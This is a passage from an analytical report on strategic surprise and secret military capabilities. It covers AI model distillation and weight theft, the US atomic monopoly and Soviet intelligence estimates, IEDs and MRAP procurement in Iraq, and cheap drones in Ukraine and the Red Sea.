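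Keeping a capability secret has drawbacks even in war. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) points out that a force may get poor results from a weapon it has never practised using under realistic conditions. Secrecy also interferes with planning. Green and Long report that participants in classified war games sometimes have to accept secret capabilities without learning what they do, and one American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust".

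Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons for revealing a secret capability in a crisis: to avoid direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A state that is losing may sensibly reveal a capability it would have kept secret in peacetime.

### How long an AI secret lasts

How long an AI capability lasts depends partly on what the secret is. A flaw that an AI system has found in an enemy's software is useful until someone patches it. A frontier model still works after a rival has built one just as good, but by then the rival knows what such a model can do and can use its own for defence.

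Software patching should become a greater threat to secret exploits as AI improves. Axelrod and Iliev argued in 2014 that a growing market for zero-day exploits would lead more people to search for flaws, make each exploit less likely to stay usable and encourage earlier use. AI adds to that search. If several companies' models are similar and examine the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so the low rediscovery rates in the browser study may not hold. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, called the first mover's advantage in this field significant but perishable in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. Whoever has the better system first can repair its own software or plant exploits in an opponent's.

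Finding a flaw does not remove it, however. Axelrod and Iliev cite a 2012 study by Shahzad and colleagues in which about 30% of disclosed vulnerabilities remained unpatched after a month. The figure is old, and AI may speed up repairs as well as discovery. But a public patch also helps attackers locate the flaw and use it against anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

Publication can end a secret at once. A developer that releases an open-weight model makes it available to every state and can't take it back, and even a product demonstration shows competitors that a result is possible. A rival that stole a closed model's parameters would also have a complete copy. The owner might not notice the theft because it would still have the original, much as a government can keep relying on a secret that a spy has already sold.

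A rival can also copy some of what a model does through distillation, without access to the model's parameters. The rival sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and collects the answers, along with the reasoning behind them when available. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar output.

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies have collected billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, which has significantly shortened their development times. The agencies include DeepSeek's V3 and R1 among the models trained this way. If they are right, some of what surprised Washington in January 2025 came from American models. Chinese officials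 defend distillation as a standard technique.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that distillation has spread from research into industry but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Companies can also make distillation harder. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which simulated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards, but in only 0.2% against those of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer safeguards protect the hidden reasoning, but a student model can still learn from the answers that every user sees.

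A company that releases its model to the public exposes it to distillation, which it could avoid by keeping the model private. If an army relies on the same model, its advantage won't last as long, because rivals can copy from the public version even while the army's own system sits unused. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, therefore proposes that the Pentagon station liaisons inside AI companies and arrange a period of exclusive access before a model with breakthrough capabilities goes on sale.

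A state would have to use that period quickly. The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. On the yearly scale of the worked example, an advantage that disappears within a year has almost no persistence, so its owner should use it even for small prizes. But Elbaum also says that an army gains an edge only after it has integrated, tested and deployed a model, so some advantages may expire before anyone is ready to use them.

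### What the timing model leaves out

A critic on a University of Kent blog objected in 2014 that the model requires its users to guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure. The objection is fair, though the table above shows how much a bad guess would reduce the payoff. A state that believes P is 0.9 will wait for a four. If P is really 0.5, it gets 3.65 instead of 4.30, a loss of 15%. A state that makes the opposite mistake, and acts at two when it should have waited for a four, loses only about 6%. Overestimating persistence is therefore the worse error in this example. It is probably also the easier one to make, since an opponent who discovers a secret has good reason to keep quiet about it.

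The die example also leaves out the opponent, who can avoid a confrontation, replace a suspect system or strike first. The opponent can also copy a capability it has seen and use it in return. Britain and Germany both withheld chaff for fear of this. If two states hold secret capabilities that may soon lose their value, each has reason to act before the other, which makes a crisis more dangerous for both. Axelrod and Iliev left this two-sided problem for later research.

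The model also assumes that owners know what capabilities they have. The developer of a newly trained frontier AI system may not know what the system can do, and no one can save a capability for the right moment until someone has discovered it.

The owner of a secret AI capability may be a company rather than a state. In the Senate testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the US government would do if a company announced a forthcoming model that could do the work of a million top programmers. A company would have different reasons than a state for choosing when to use or reveal such a capability. Axelrod and Iliev show that when stakes are constant, as they are for a criminal selling stolen card numbers, the best policy is to use a capability as soon and for as long as possible. A company that earns money from its model every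 month is in much the same position, so a government that wanted to save the capability for a war would have to pay or force the company to wait.

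## The atomic bomb: surprise from a secret breakthrough

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, three weeks after testing the first one in New Mexico. The basic physics had been public for six years, but the United States had kept its progress toward a weapon secret, much more successfully from Japan and the American public than from the Soviet Union.

### From open physics to a secret project

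In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained early in 1939 that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy, a process they called fission. In Paris that spring, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group reported that a splitting nucleus also releases more than one new neutron. If two of these neutrons each split another nucleus, and so on, the number of splitting nuclei doubles at every step. About eighty doublings split a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second.

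Any physicist could read this in a journal. The hard part was making the material. The kind of uranium that can sustain an explosive reaction, uranium-235, makes up only 0.7% of the natural metal and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. The alternative is plutonium, which has to be made in a nuclear reactor.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing on fission. Joliot-Curie refused, but by 1940 American physicists were withholding their papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading physicists' names no longer appeared in the journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

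The US Army took over the American work that year as the Manhattan Project. It cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it as vice-president and received his first full briefing in April 1945, after Roosevelt's death made him president.

### Who was surprised, and by what

Japan's army and navy had each funded a small atomic research project. In 1943 a committee of physicists advising the navy concluded that a bomb was possible, but that not even the United States could build one before the war ended. The Defense Science Board's word "inconceivable" is therefore too strong for Japan's scientists, who had conceived of the bomb but underestimated American industry. The word fits the country's leaders better. Some officers doubted that the Hiroshima bomb was atomic until the physicist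 Yoshio Nishina inspected the ruins two days later and confirmed it.

Leaders in Tokyo then argued about how many more bombs the Americans had. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the navy chief of staff, thought they could have material for only a few. He was close to the truth, since a third bomb would not have been ready until after the middle of August. But the war minister, Korechika Anami, told his colleagues that the Americans might have a hundred. His source was a captured American pilot who knew nothing about the bomb and had made up the number under threat of death.

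Americans learned of the project from a White House statement on the day of the Hiroshima attack. Six days later the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how scientists had built the bomb.

Soviet leaders had known about the Manhattan Project for years. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* recounts that the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940, that the German invasion stopped the work, and that physicists resumed it on a laboratory scale after the battle of Stalingrad. Spies supplied much of the information they lacked. A report by AFSA (1950), an American codebreaking agency, describes Soviet messages from 1944 that refer to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, by the cover name REST. Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the Americans had an unusual new weapon, as the political scientist Peter Grace recounts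 on SpyCast (2026). Stalin, who already knew what Truman meant, showed little interest.

He may still have misjudged its importance. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Stalin did not take the weapon fully seriously until Hiroshima. He put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme only on 20 August 1945. A more charitable reading is that a country fighting for survival had little to spare for a weapon that might not work. On either reading, the destruction of Hiroshima changed Soviet priorities more than years of good intelligence had.

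### The dispute over Japan's surrender

Early on 9 August the Soviet Union, until then neutral in the Pacific war, invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. The second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki later that morning. Japan's six-man Supreme War Council split evenly over surrender terms, and that night Emperor Hirohito sided with those who would accept the Allied terms if he could keep his throne. Japan gave in on 14 August. Historians have argued ever since about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet invasion did more to bring about the surrender.

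In *The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender* (1998), Sadao Asada argues that the bomb was the most important cause of the surrender. It strengthened the officials who wanted peace and let the army blame defeat on enemy science instead of its own failure. Asada also notes that Hirohito told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the war must end. Richard Frank reaches a similar conclusion in *Downfall* (1999). Japan's generals hoped to inflict such heavy losses on an invasion that the Americans would offer better terms, but an enemy who could destroy cities one at a time from the air might never need to invade.

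Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack than to the bomb. For three days after Hiroshima, the Japanese government was still waiting to hear whether the Soviet Union would mediate with the Americans, and the Supreme War Council did not meet to discuss surrender until Soviet troops had crossed the border. The attack ended any hope of mediation and raised the prospect of a Soviet occupation. The earlier air raids lend Hasegawa's argument some support, since they had burnt out some sixty Japanese cities without producing a surrender.

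Hirohito's words support both sides. In his broadcast of 15 August, he spoke of "a new and most cruel bomb" but did not mention the Soviet Union. In a message to his armed forces two days later, he mentioned the Soviet attack but not the bomb. He probably chose the reason most likely to persuade each audience, since a bomb on the home islands meant less to undefeated troops in China.

The bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet attack came only three days apart, so the evidence does not support a firm ranking of their effects. The bomb seems to have hastened the emperor's decision to surrender, while the Soviet attack removed the main alternative. The timing of the Soviet attack was also a surprise, because most Japanese planners had expected it later. The bomb still counts as a strategic surprise even if it did not end the war by itself, because Japan's remaining strategy depended on an American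 invasion, and Japan could no longer assume that one would come.

### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power for the next four years, but it had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives these totals, with the yield converted here to kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT:

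| Year | Weapons | Total yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures for the same years (6, 11, 32, 110 and 235). In both series, most of the growth came in 1948 and 1949.

Even the lower figures overstate what the Americans could have used at short notice. In April 1947 they probably had the parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. According to David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and as late as 1948 only about thirty B-29 bombers could carry the bombs. Each aircraft carried a single bomb (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013).

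American leaders had expected their monopoly to give them more diplomatic leverage. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, went to a London conference in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket and conceded nothing. Soviet leaders seem to have decided that looking frightened would invite more pressure.

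In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent about sixty B-29s to Britain, partly as a nuclear threat, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The western powers supplied the city by air until the Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949. Using atomic bombs to end the blockade would have meant starting a world war over transport access to Berlin. Washington was also unsure whether Soviet provocations in these years were local or part of something global (Barlow 2009).

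American officers were also not confident that the bomb would win such a war. The *Harmon Report* (1949), a study by American officers of a planned atomic offensive against the Soviet Union, concluded that the attack would not bring about surrender by itself. The officers expected shortages, particularly of aircraft, to gradually handicap the Soviet forces. Soviet commanders would probably limit, postpone or abandon some campaigns, but the officers could not predict which. The Soviet army stood in the middle of Germany and could have moved west while the Americans were still assembling their bombs.

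The monopoly may have had effects that left no trace. The Soviets did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb, but they had plenty of other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one. The bomb greatly increased the damage the United States could do, but it helped little in disputes where neither side thought that much damage was worth threatening.

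### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its own bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Lobner (2016) puts its yield at about 22 kilotons and says that, thanks to espionage, it may have closely resembled the Nagasaki bomb. American officials had expected a Soviet bomb eventually, but the date surprised them.

In a memo to Truman dated 6 July 1948, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, wrote that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was even remotely possible, and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviet test came about ten months before the first date and just under four years before the second. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite this memo, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, when they write that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, but neither date gives a gap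 that long.

The agency's other forecasts do not give five years either. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces them from October 1946, when the CIA's predecessor expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 the CIA thought one almost impossible before 1951 and doubtful before 1953, so its forecast had become less accurate after another year of study. Hillenkoetter told Congress after the test that the error was only a few months. That is roughly true counting from the date he had called remotely possible, but a planner who read the memo would have prepared for 1953.

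Most of the error came from assuming that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and did not know that the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals. They should have doubted the surveys when a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The CIA's analysts reasoned that the Soviets did not have enough ore for such a programme, and kept their estimate.

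They also watched the wrong kind of reactor. To make plutonium, the Soviets needed a reactor that used either heavy water or very pure graphite. A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate reports definite proof of a large heavy-water programme and not even a rumour of suitable graphite. If the Soviets depended on heavy water, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The official who wrote the note added that he could not dismiss a graphite reactor, which is what the Soviets had built. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the head of the Soviet programme had told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker.

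Espionage also helped the Soviets, saving them a year or two according to Burr (2009), a nuclear historian at the National Security Archive. After Hiroshima, they also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

The Americans did much better at detecting the test than at predicting it. On 3 September, a US weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused all the others. The Air Force still sent up more aircraft and had laboratories examine the samples, because checking an alert cost little. Yet on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, the CIA's research office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

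Truman announced the test on 23 September, and this time Stalin was probably the one surprised. He had wanted to keep the bomb secret to avoid provoking a faster American programme, and he did not know that the Americans could detect a test from so far away.

The American response was what Stalin had hoped to avoid. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and in April his officials produced NSC 68, a policy paper calling for a huge increase in military spending. Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June. Burr also links the invasion to the Soviet test, because the bomb made Stalin more confident about approving it, though the communist victory in China must also have encouraged him. The American stockpile grew from 170 weapons in 1949 to 1,169 in 1953. Only part of that growth was a reaction to the Soviet bomb, because the Americans had already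 begun mass-producing an improved design in March 1949.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

After underestimating the Soviet bomb, American intelligence soon overestimated it. In October 1949 the Air Force judged that the Soviet Union could bomb the north-western United States with atomic weapons and fly its aircraft home. But Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

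A larger error of this kind followed Sputnik. The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced plans for a satellite, and Langan Riekhof and Lin say the launch on 4 October 1957 surprised Americans because the seemingly backward Soviet Union managed it first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts could see that the Soviets were able to build intercontinental missiles but had little evidence of how many existed, so they estimated how many a determined Soviet government could build.

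In early 1960 American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 such missiles on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the "missile gap". President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of evidence from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, but he would not reveal intelligence to prove his point. Photographs from the first American spy satellites settled the matter, and in September 1961 the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, which would make even the lowest figure in the earlier forecast about 35 times too high. The Soviet missile was huge, took hours to fuel and needed a launch site that was easy to find, so Khrushchev had built very few and was waiting for a better one.

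Analysts who had assumed in 1949 that the Soviets could not build a bomb quickly, because they seemed to lack the uranium, were by 1960 assuming that the Soviets would build missiles simply because they could. Having been surprised before probably made the later assumption more attractive, but it cannot fully explain it. American intelligence had already exaggerated the number of Soviet bombers in the mid-1950s, before Sputnik. The Air Force, which usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, also wanted more missiles of its own. Norris reports that General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, suggested to Kennedy that the country needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The government settled on 1,000, which was still far more than the Soviet force of 1961 could justify.

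### What made the surprise strategic

An atomic bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, known as the critical mass. With less, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. A state that has made half of what it needs therefore has no bomb, and its rivals may see no change in its military power until the month it finishes. This is why the CIA's error of a few years mattered so much. The Soviet Union went from no nuclear weapons to a successful test while American planners thought they had until 1953.

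The demonstration was also hard to dispute. Japanese officers questioned the first reports from Hiroshima for about two days, but after Nishina's visit they could argue only about how many bombs the United States had. Even a test on the steppe of Kazakhstan scattered debris that aircraft could collect over the Pacific.

Nobody had a defence ready against the atomic bomb. Air defences in the Second World War worked by wearing the attacker down, since bombers had to return many times to destroy a target. Losing about a fifth of the aircraft, as in the Schweinfurt and Regensburg raids, could halt such a campaign, but it would do little to stop an atomic attack. If fifty aircraft each carried one bomb and the defenders shot down ten, forty bombs could still reach their targets.

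The need for scarce material and large plants limited the American advantage and determined how long it lasted. Because of it, the United States had only 13 weapons two years after Hiroshima, and the Soviets took four years to copy a weapon whose design their spies had largely obtained. The Soviets could use stolen drawings to avoid mistakes, but they still had to obtain the uranium and build the reactor. The plants also gave an opponent something to look for. In July 1947, two years before the Soviet test, three railway cars of distilled calcium left Bitterfeld for a uranium works outside Moscow, and the Americans obtained the shipping papers.

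## Roadside bombs and cheap drones: surprise from known technology

Bomb-makers in Iraq could build a roadside bomb from a few old artillery shells, a battery and part of a cordless telephone. *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007) gives an American military count of more than 81,000 IED attacks in Iraq between March 2003 and September 2007. The scale of the attacks and the speed with which the bomb-makers changed their designs surprised American officers.

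### Warnings before 2003

Mines accounted for 23% of American vehicle losses in the Second World War, 56% in Korea and 70% in Vietnam, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008). The audit also lists advice the Pentagon had received, including an army report after the 1991 Gulf War that recommended building mine resistance into all future tactical vehicles. A 1994 report on Somalia called the Humvee, the army's standard light truck, a death trap if it set off an anti-tank mine, even with a protection kit.

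Rhodesia and South Africa had already built better vehicles, trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast from below to the sides. According to the audit, such vehicles reduced mine injuries by 60 to 70% and almost eliminated deaths. The army cancelled a small purchase of mine-protected vehicles in 2001, then compared seven models in a study in April 2002. Before the invasion of Iraq, it told its commanders to expect remote-controlled roadside bombs and car bombs during the war and occupation.

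*MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009) points out that the Pentagon's civilian leaders expected to leave Iraq quickly, so they had little reason to spend money on mine-resistant trucks for a long occupation.

### Radio triggers and jammers

On 29 March 2003 a bomb in the boot of a taxi killed four American soldiers at a checkpoint near Najaf. By December, IEDs were causing about half of American combat deaths. Insurgents at first threw charges under moving vehicles, but soon hid bombs beside the road and set them off by radio. American troops had already encountered a few radio-controlled bombs in Afghanistan in 2002, according to an extract from Atkinson's series in Small Wars Journal.

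In a radio-controlled bomb, a receiver closes the firing circuit when it picks up a signal from, for example, a telephone or car-key transmitter. A jammer on a passing vehicle transmits on the same frequency, so the receiver cannot pick out the signal. The bomb-maker can then switch to a frequency the jammer doesn't cover. By the summer of 2005 the United States had sent thousands of jammers to Iraq and Afghanistan, but *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that they were all for vehicles, leaving soldiers on foot without any. In early 2006 radio still set off 70% of the bombs in some areas. American specialists tracked the frequencies in a file they called the "Mother of All Spreadsheets" (Atkinson, 2007, *If you don't go after the network*). The Pentagon eventually spent more than $3 billion on 14 types of jammer, some of which also blocked American radios.

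Better jammers then pushed bombers towards triggers that use no radio and so cannot be jammed. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2011) says that by then most roadside bombs were wired to a button, and the person pressing it had to stay close enough for troops to catch or shoot him. A pressure plate, which fires when something presses on it, lets the bomber leave, but it also kills civilians who happen to drive over it. According to StrategyPage, this made pressure plates less popular with the Taliban, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* describes pressure bombs made of wood and fertiliser as the weapon of choice in Afghanistan. Neither article gives a count.

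### Larger charges and stronger vehicles

Troops and insurgents competed over armour as well as triggers. In August 2003 manufacturers were building only 51 armoured Humvees a month, so troops bolted scrap metal to their trucks and lined them with sandbags and plywood. Production reached 400 a month in September 2004. As armoured Humvees became more common, insurgents buried larger bombs under the road to hit the vehicles from below, where they were weakest.

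From early 2005 they also used explosively formed penetrators, in which the blast turns a metal dish into a fast slug that cuts through armour. Use of these devices rose from about one a week to one every other day between spring and summer of that year. Lamb and colleagues say they never made up more than 5 to 10% of the bombs but caused 40% of IED casualties. On those figures, a penetrator caused on average between six and thirteen times as many casualties as an ordinary bomb. Most IEDs needed only common parts, but American defence officials suspected Iran of supplying the newer technology, according to the Congressional Research Service.

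On 3 August 2005 a buried bomb near Haditha destroyed a 26-ton armoured carrier and killed 14 marines. Over the next year, attacks from below in the Marines' part of Iraq rose from a few a month to four a day.

By then, commanders had been asking for better vehicles for two years. In June 2003 a military police commander requested armoured security vehicles, and the 101st Airborne Division asked for more armour later that summer. On 17 February 2005 the Marines in Iraq submitted an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, the American name for trucks with V-shaped hulls. In June the head of the Marine Corps chose armoured Humvees instead, and in August, the month of the Haditha bomb, his staff stopped processing the request.

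The decision was partly reasonable, because the Humvee production line was already running. But the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the armoured Humvee did not adequately protect marines from blasts below, and that a marine in an MRAP was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured. *Study faults vehicle choice* (Lardner, 2008) reports that an internal Marine study attributed hundreds of deaths and injuries to the refusal. The true number depends on how quickly manufacturers could have delivered MRAPs. Nine possible suppliers had answered a Marine inquiry in December 2004, but none had an order to build on that scale.

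New requests followed in May and July 2006, and the Pentagon awarded the first MRAP contracts in November, 21 months after the original request. In May 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. Shipping 12,073 of them to the war zones took only 18 more months. By July 2009 manufacturers had produced 16,204, of which 13,848 were in the field, according to DefenceTalk's *Defense Acquisitions*. Each cost up to $1 million.

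The MRAPs arrived too late to show clearly what they could do in Iraq. Large numbers began to reach the country in the autumn of 2007, when attacks had been falling since June. Barry McCaffrey, a retired American general, called them "the wrong vehicle, too late". CSBA, a Washington defence research centre, asked in its October 2007 report *Of IEDs and MRAPs* whether rushing them into production would leave the force less able to do its other work. Lamb and colleagues disagree with McCaffrey. They think the requirement was valid and that the Pentagon should have had some MRAPs ready, though not as many as it eventually needed.

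### Attacks on the bomb-making networks

Officers had talked since 2003 about working "left of boom", meaning finding the people who paid for, built and planted bombs before the bombs went off. But in 2005 the Pentagon's task force was still spending four-fifths of its money on stopping bombs or limiting their blast. One project spent more than $2 million training honeybees to stick out their tongues when they smelled explosives, before officials asked how a platoon would care for the bees.

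Investigators took fingerprints and other traces from recovered bombs and combined them with intelligence to identify the makers. In *How the IED Won*, Shell (2017) says that raids based on this kind of work killed or captured 691 people in Iraq over 18 months. During the same period, the United States sent reinforcements in the troop surge, and Sunni tribes began working with American troops against the insurgents. Shell, a US Navy bomb-disposal officer who served in both wars, concludes that the effect of the raids is hard to separate from the effects of these other changes.

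American forces used similar countermeasures in Afghanistan, but without the same political change as in Iraq. The number of attacks needed to cause one casualty rose from 5 to 20 over the war in Iraq, but fell from 14 to 11 in Afghanistan by 2010. Coalition casualties in Afghanistan dropped later, as Afghan troops took over the fighting, and attacks on those troops rose by 124% in 2012. The comparison is loose because the two countries differed in terrain and in the kind of bomb used, but it supports Shell's view that local politics mattered more than equipment.

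### The cost of the response

No complete official series of attacks by year seems to be public. The daily rates for Iraq below come from Atkinson's reporting.

| Period | IED attacks per day in Iraq |
|---|---|
| Mid-2004 | about 15 |
| 2005 | about 30 |
| January 2006 | about 50 |
| 2007, to September | about 100 |

The two later figures include bombs that troops found before they exploded, so the table overstates the rise. Even so, the growth helps explain how American forces could protect each vehicle better and still lose more people. For example, 15 bombs a day that each had a one in five chance of causing a casualty would cause three casualties a day on average, while 100 bombs a day with a one in twenty chance each would cause five.

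IEDs caused nearly two-thirds of the 3,100 American combat deaths in Iraq up to September 2007. Counting killed and wounded together, the Congressional Research Service attributes more than 60% of American combat casualties in Iraq and 50% in Afghanistan to IEDs, though its 21 November version (Congressional Research Service, 2007) puts the Iraq share at over 70%. Shell counts more than 3,500 American deaths from IEDs across both wars, which he describes as 60% of all American fatalities in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan. His Iraq percentage fits combat deaths better than total deaths, since the Center for Public Integrity's *Leaked report details failure to get armored vehicles to Marines in Iraq* gives 2,145 IED deaths there by November 2008, about half of all American deaths in Iraq by then.

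The Pentagon's main agency for countering roadside bombs, the Joint IED Defeat Organization, began as an army task force of 12 and had about 3,600 staff by the time of a U.S. House hearing five years later. Congress gave it more than $18 billion up to the 2011 fiscal year, according to *Warfighter Support* (2012), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. The MRAP programme received another $40 billion or more between the 2005 and 2010 fiscal years.

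Several official reviewers doubted that anyone knew what this money had achieved. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) reports that a House subcommittee concluded in 2008 that it was "impossible to demonstrate" which of the organisation's programmes worked. The GAO found in 2012 that the organisation still measured its activity, such as how many projects it had assessed, more than its results. Different parts of the Pentagon had also spent $104 million on six overlapping systems for disabling bombs with directed energy. A later inspection found that the organisation's successor had never established whether more than $100 million worth of equipment worked, according to Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016).

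These reviews are stronger evidence of bad accounting than of useless equipment. Troops found and cleared 40% of bombs in the first months of the wars and 60% by the end of 2011, and a smaller share of attacks in Iraq hurt anyone as the war went on. But without better records, the Pentagon could not tell which jammers worked, so it was slower to drop the ones that didn't.

Shell also compares a $265 bomb with the $525,000 armoured vehicle it could disable. The comparison leaves out the bombs that failed. At twenty attacks per casualty, the insurgents spent about $5,300 on bombs for each casualty, plus whatever they paid the people who planted them. A disabled vehicle may also have saved its crew, which was the reason for buying it. Even so, the exchange cost the insurgents far less than it cost their opponents.

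### Cheap drones in Ukraine

By May 2017, when Shell wrote, the Islamic State was using hobby drones fitted with grenades, and fighters in eastern Ukraine had tried the same thing. Russia had about five years' notice before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but its units arrived with few small drones and little protection against them.

Off-the-shelf quadcopters soon let a platoon find targets that it would once have needed an aircraft to see. The first-person-view (FPV) drone, a racing drone whose pilot wears goggles showing the picture from its camera, came into wide use the following year. Ukrainian workshops attached explosive charges, often the warheads of old anti-tank grenades, to make guided weapons for about $500 each.

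The first-person-view (FPV) drone differed little from a hobby drone, since its motors, camera and radio link all came from the hobby market. But military pilots flew it into tanks and trenches, and armies had never before used guided weapons in such numbers. Ukraine bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research centre, estimated in February 2025 that small drones caused 60 to 70% of Russian equipment damage and losses. They also reported that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones never reached their target, but the drones are cheap enough to make up for these failures. If one drone in four arrives and one arrival in three destroys a vehicle, destroying a vehicle takes twelve drones on average, worth about $6,000. A tank costs millions, though the $6,000 excludes pilots, scouts and the artillery that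 forces vehicles to stop.

The contest over radio links then went much as it had in Iraq. Both sides jammed the drones' signals, and pilots changed frequencies. In 2024 Russian units began to use large numbers of drones that trail a thin glass fibre back to the pilot, and Ukraine copied them. Jammers can't affect a signal inside a fibre, just as they couldn't affect the bombers' wires. This idea was old too, as armies had steered anti-tank missiles by wire since the 1950s. The fibre can snag and limits the range, so radio drones remain in use, some with AI guidance for the last part of the flight.

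Small drones helped Ukraine resist a larger army, but Russia learned to build and fly them too. Both armies now avoid driving in daylight, even many kilometres behind the front. This change in how both armies fight has lasted longer than any clear lead that drones gave either one.

### Merchant ships and bomber bases

In November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in and around the Red Sea, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. By early 2025 they had attacked more than 100 ships and sunk two. About half as many ships used the Suez Canal in 2024 as in 2023. The rest mostly went around Africa, because shipping companies judged the risk too high and the insurance too expensive. Langan Riekhof and Lin say the multi-drone attacks surprised the international community. They also say the attacks shut down transit through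 the canal, which overstates the drop in traffic.

The Houthis had fired missiles at an American warship in 2016 and hit a Saudi frigate with an explosive boat in 2017, so both the group and the method were already known. Their one new weapon was the ballistic missile, which nobody had used against ships in combat before. The larger novelty was a long campaign against commercial shipping by a group with hardly any navy. Cheap flying drones deserve less credit than their reputation suggests, since a missile sank one of the two ships and an explosive boat sank the other.

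American warships sometimes fired interceptors costing about $2 million at drones that cost a few thousand dollars. An interceptor may have been worth its price if it protected a ship and its crew, but a navy can run out of interceptors long before its opponent runs out of drones.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched Operation Spider's Web. Its agents had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Lorries carried the cabins close to several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The roofs opened by remote control, and pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, using open-source autopilot software. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10.

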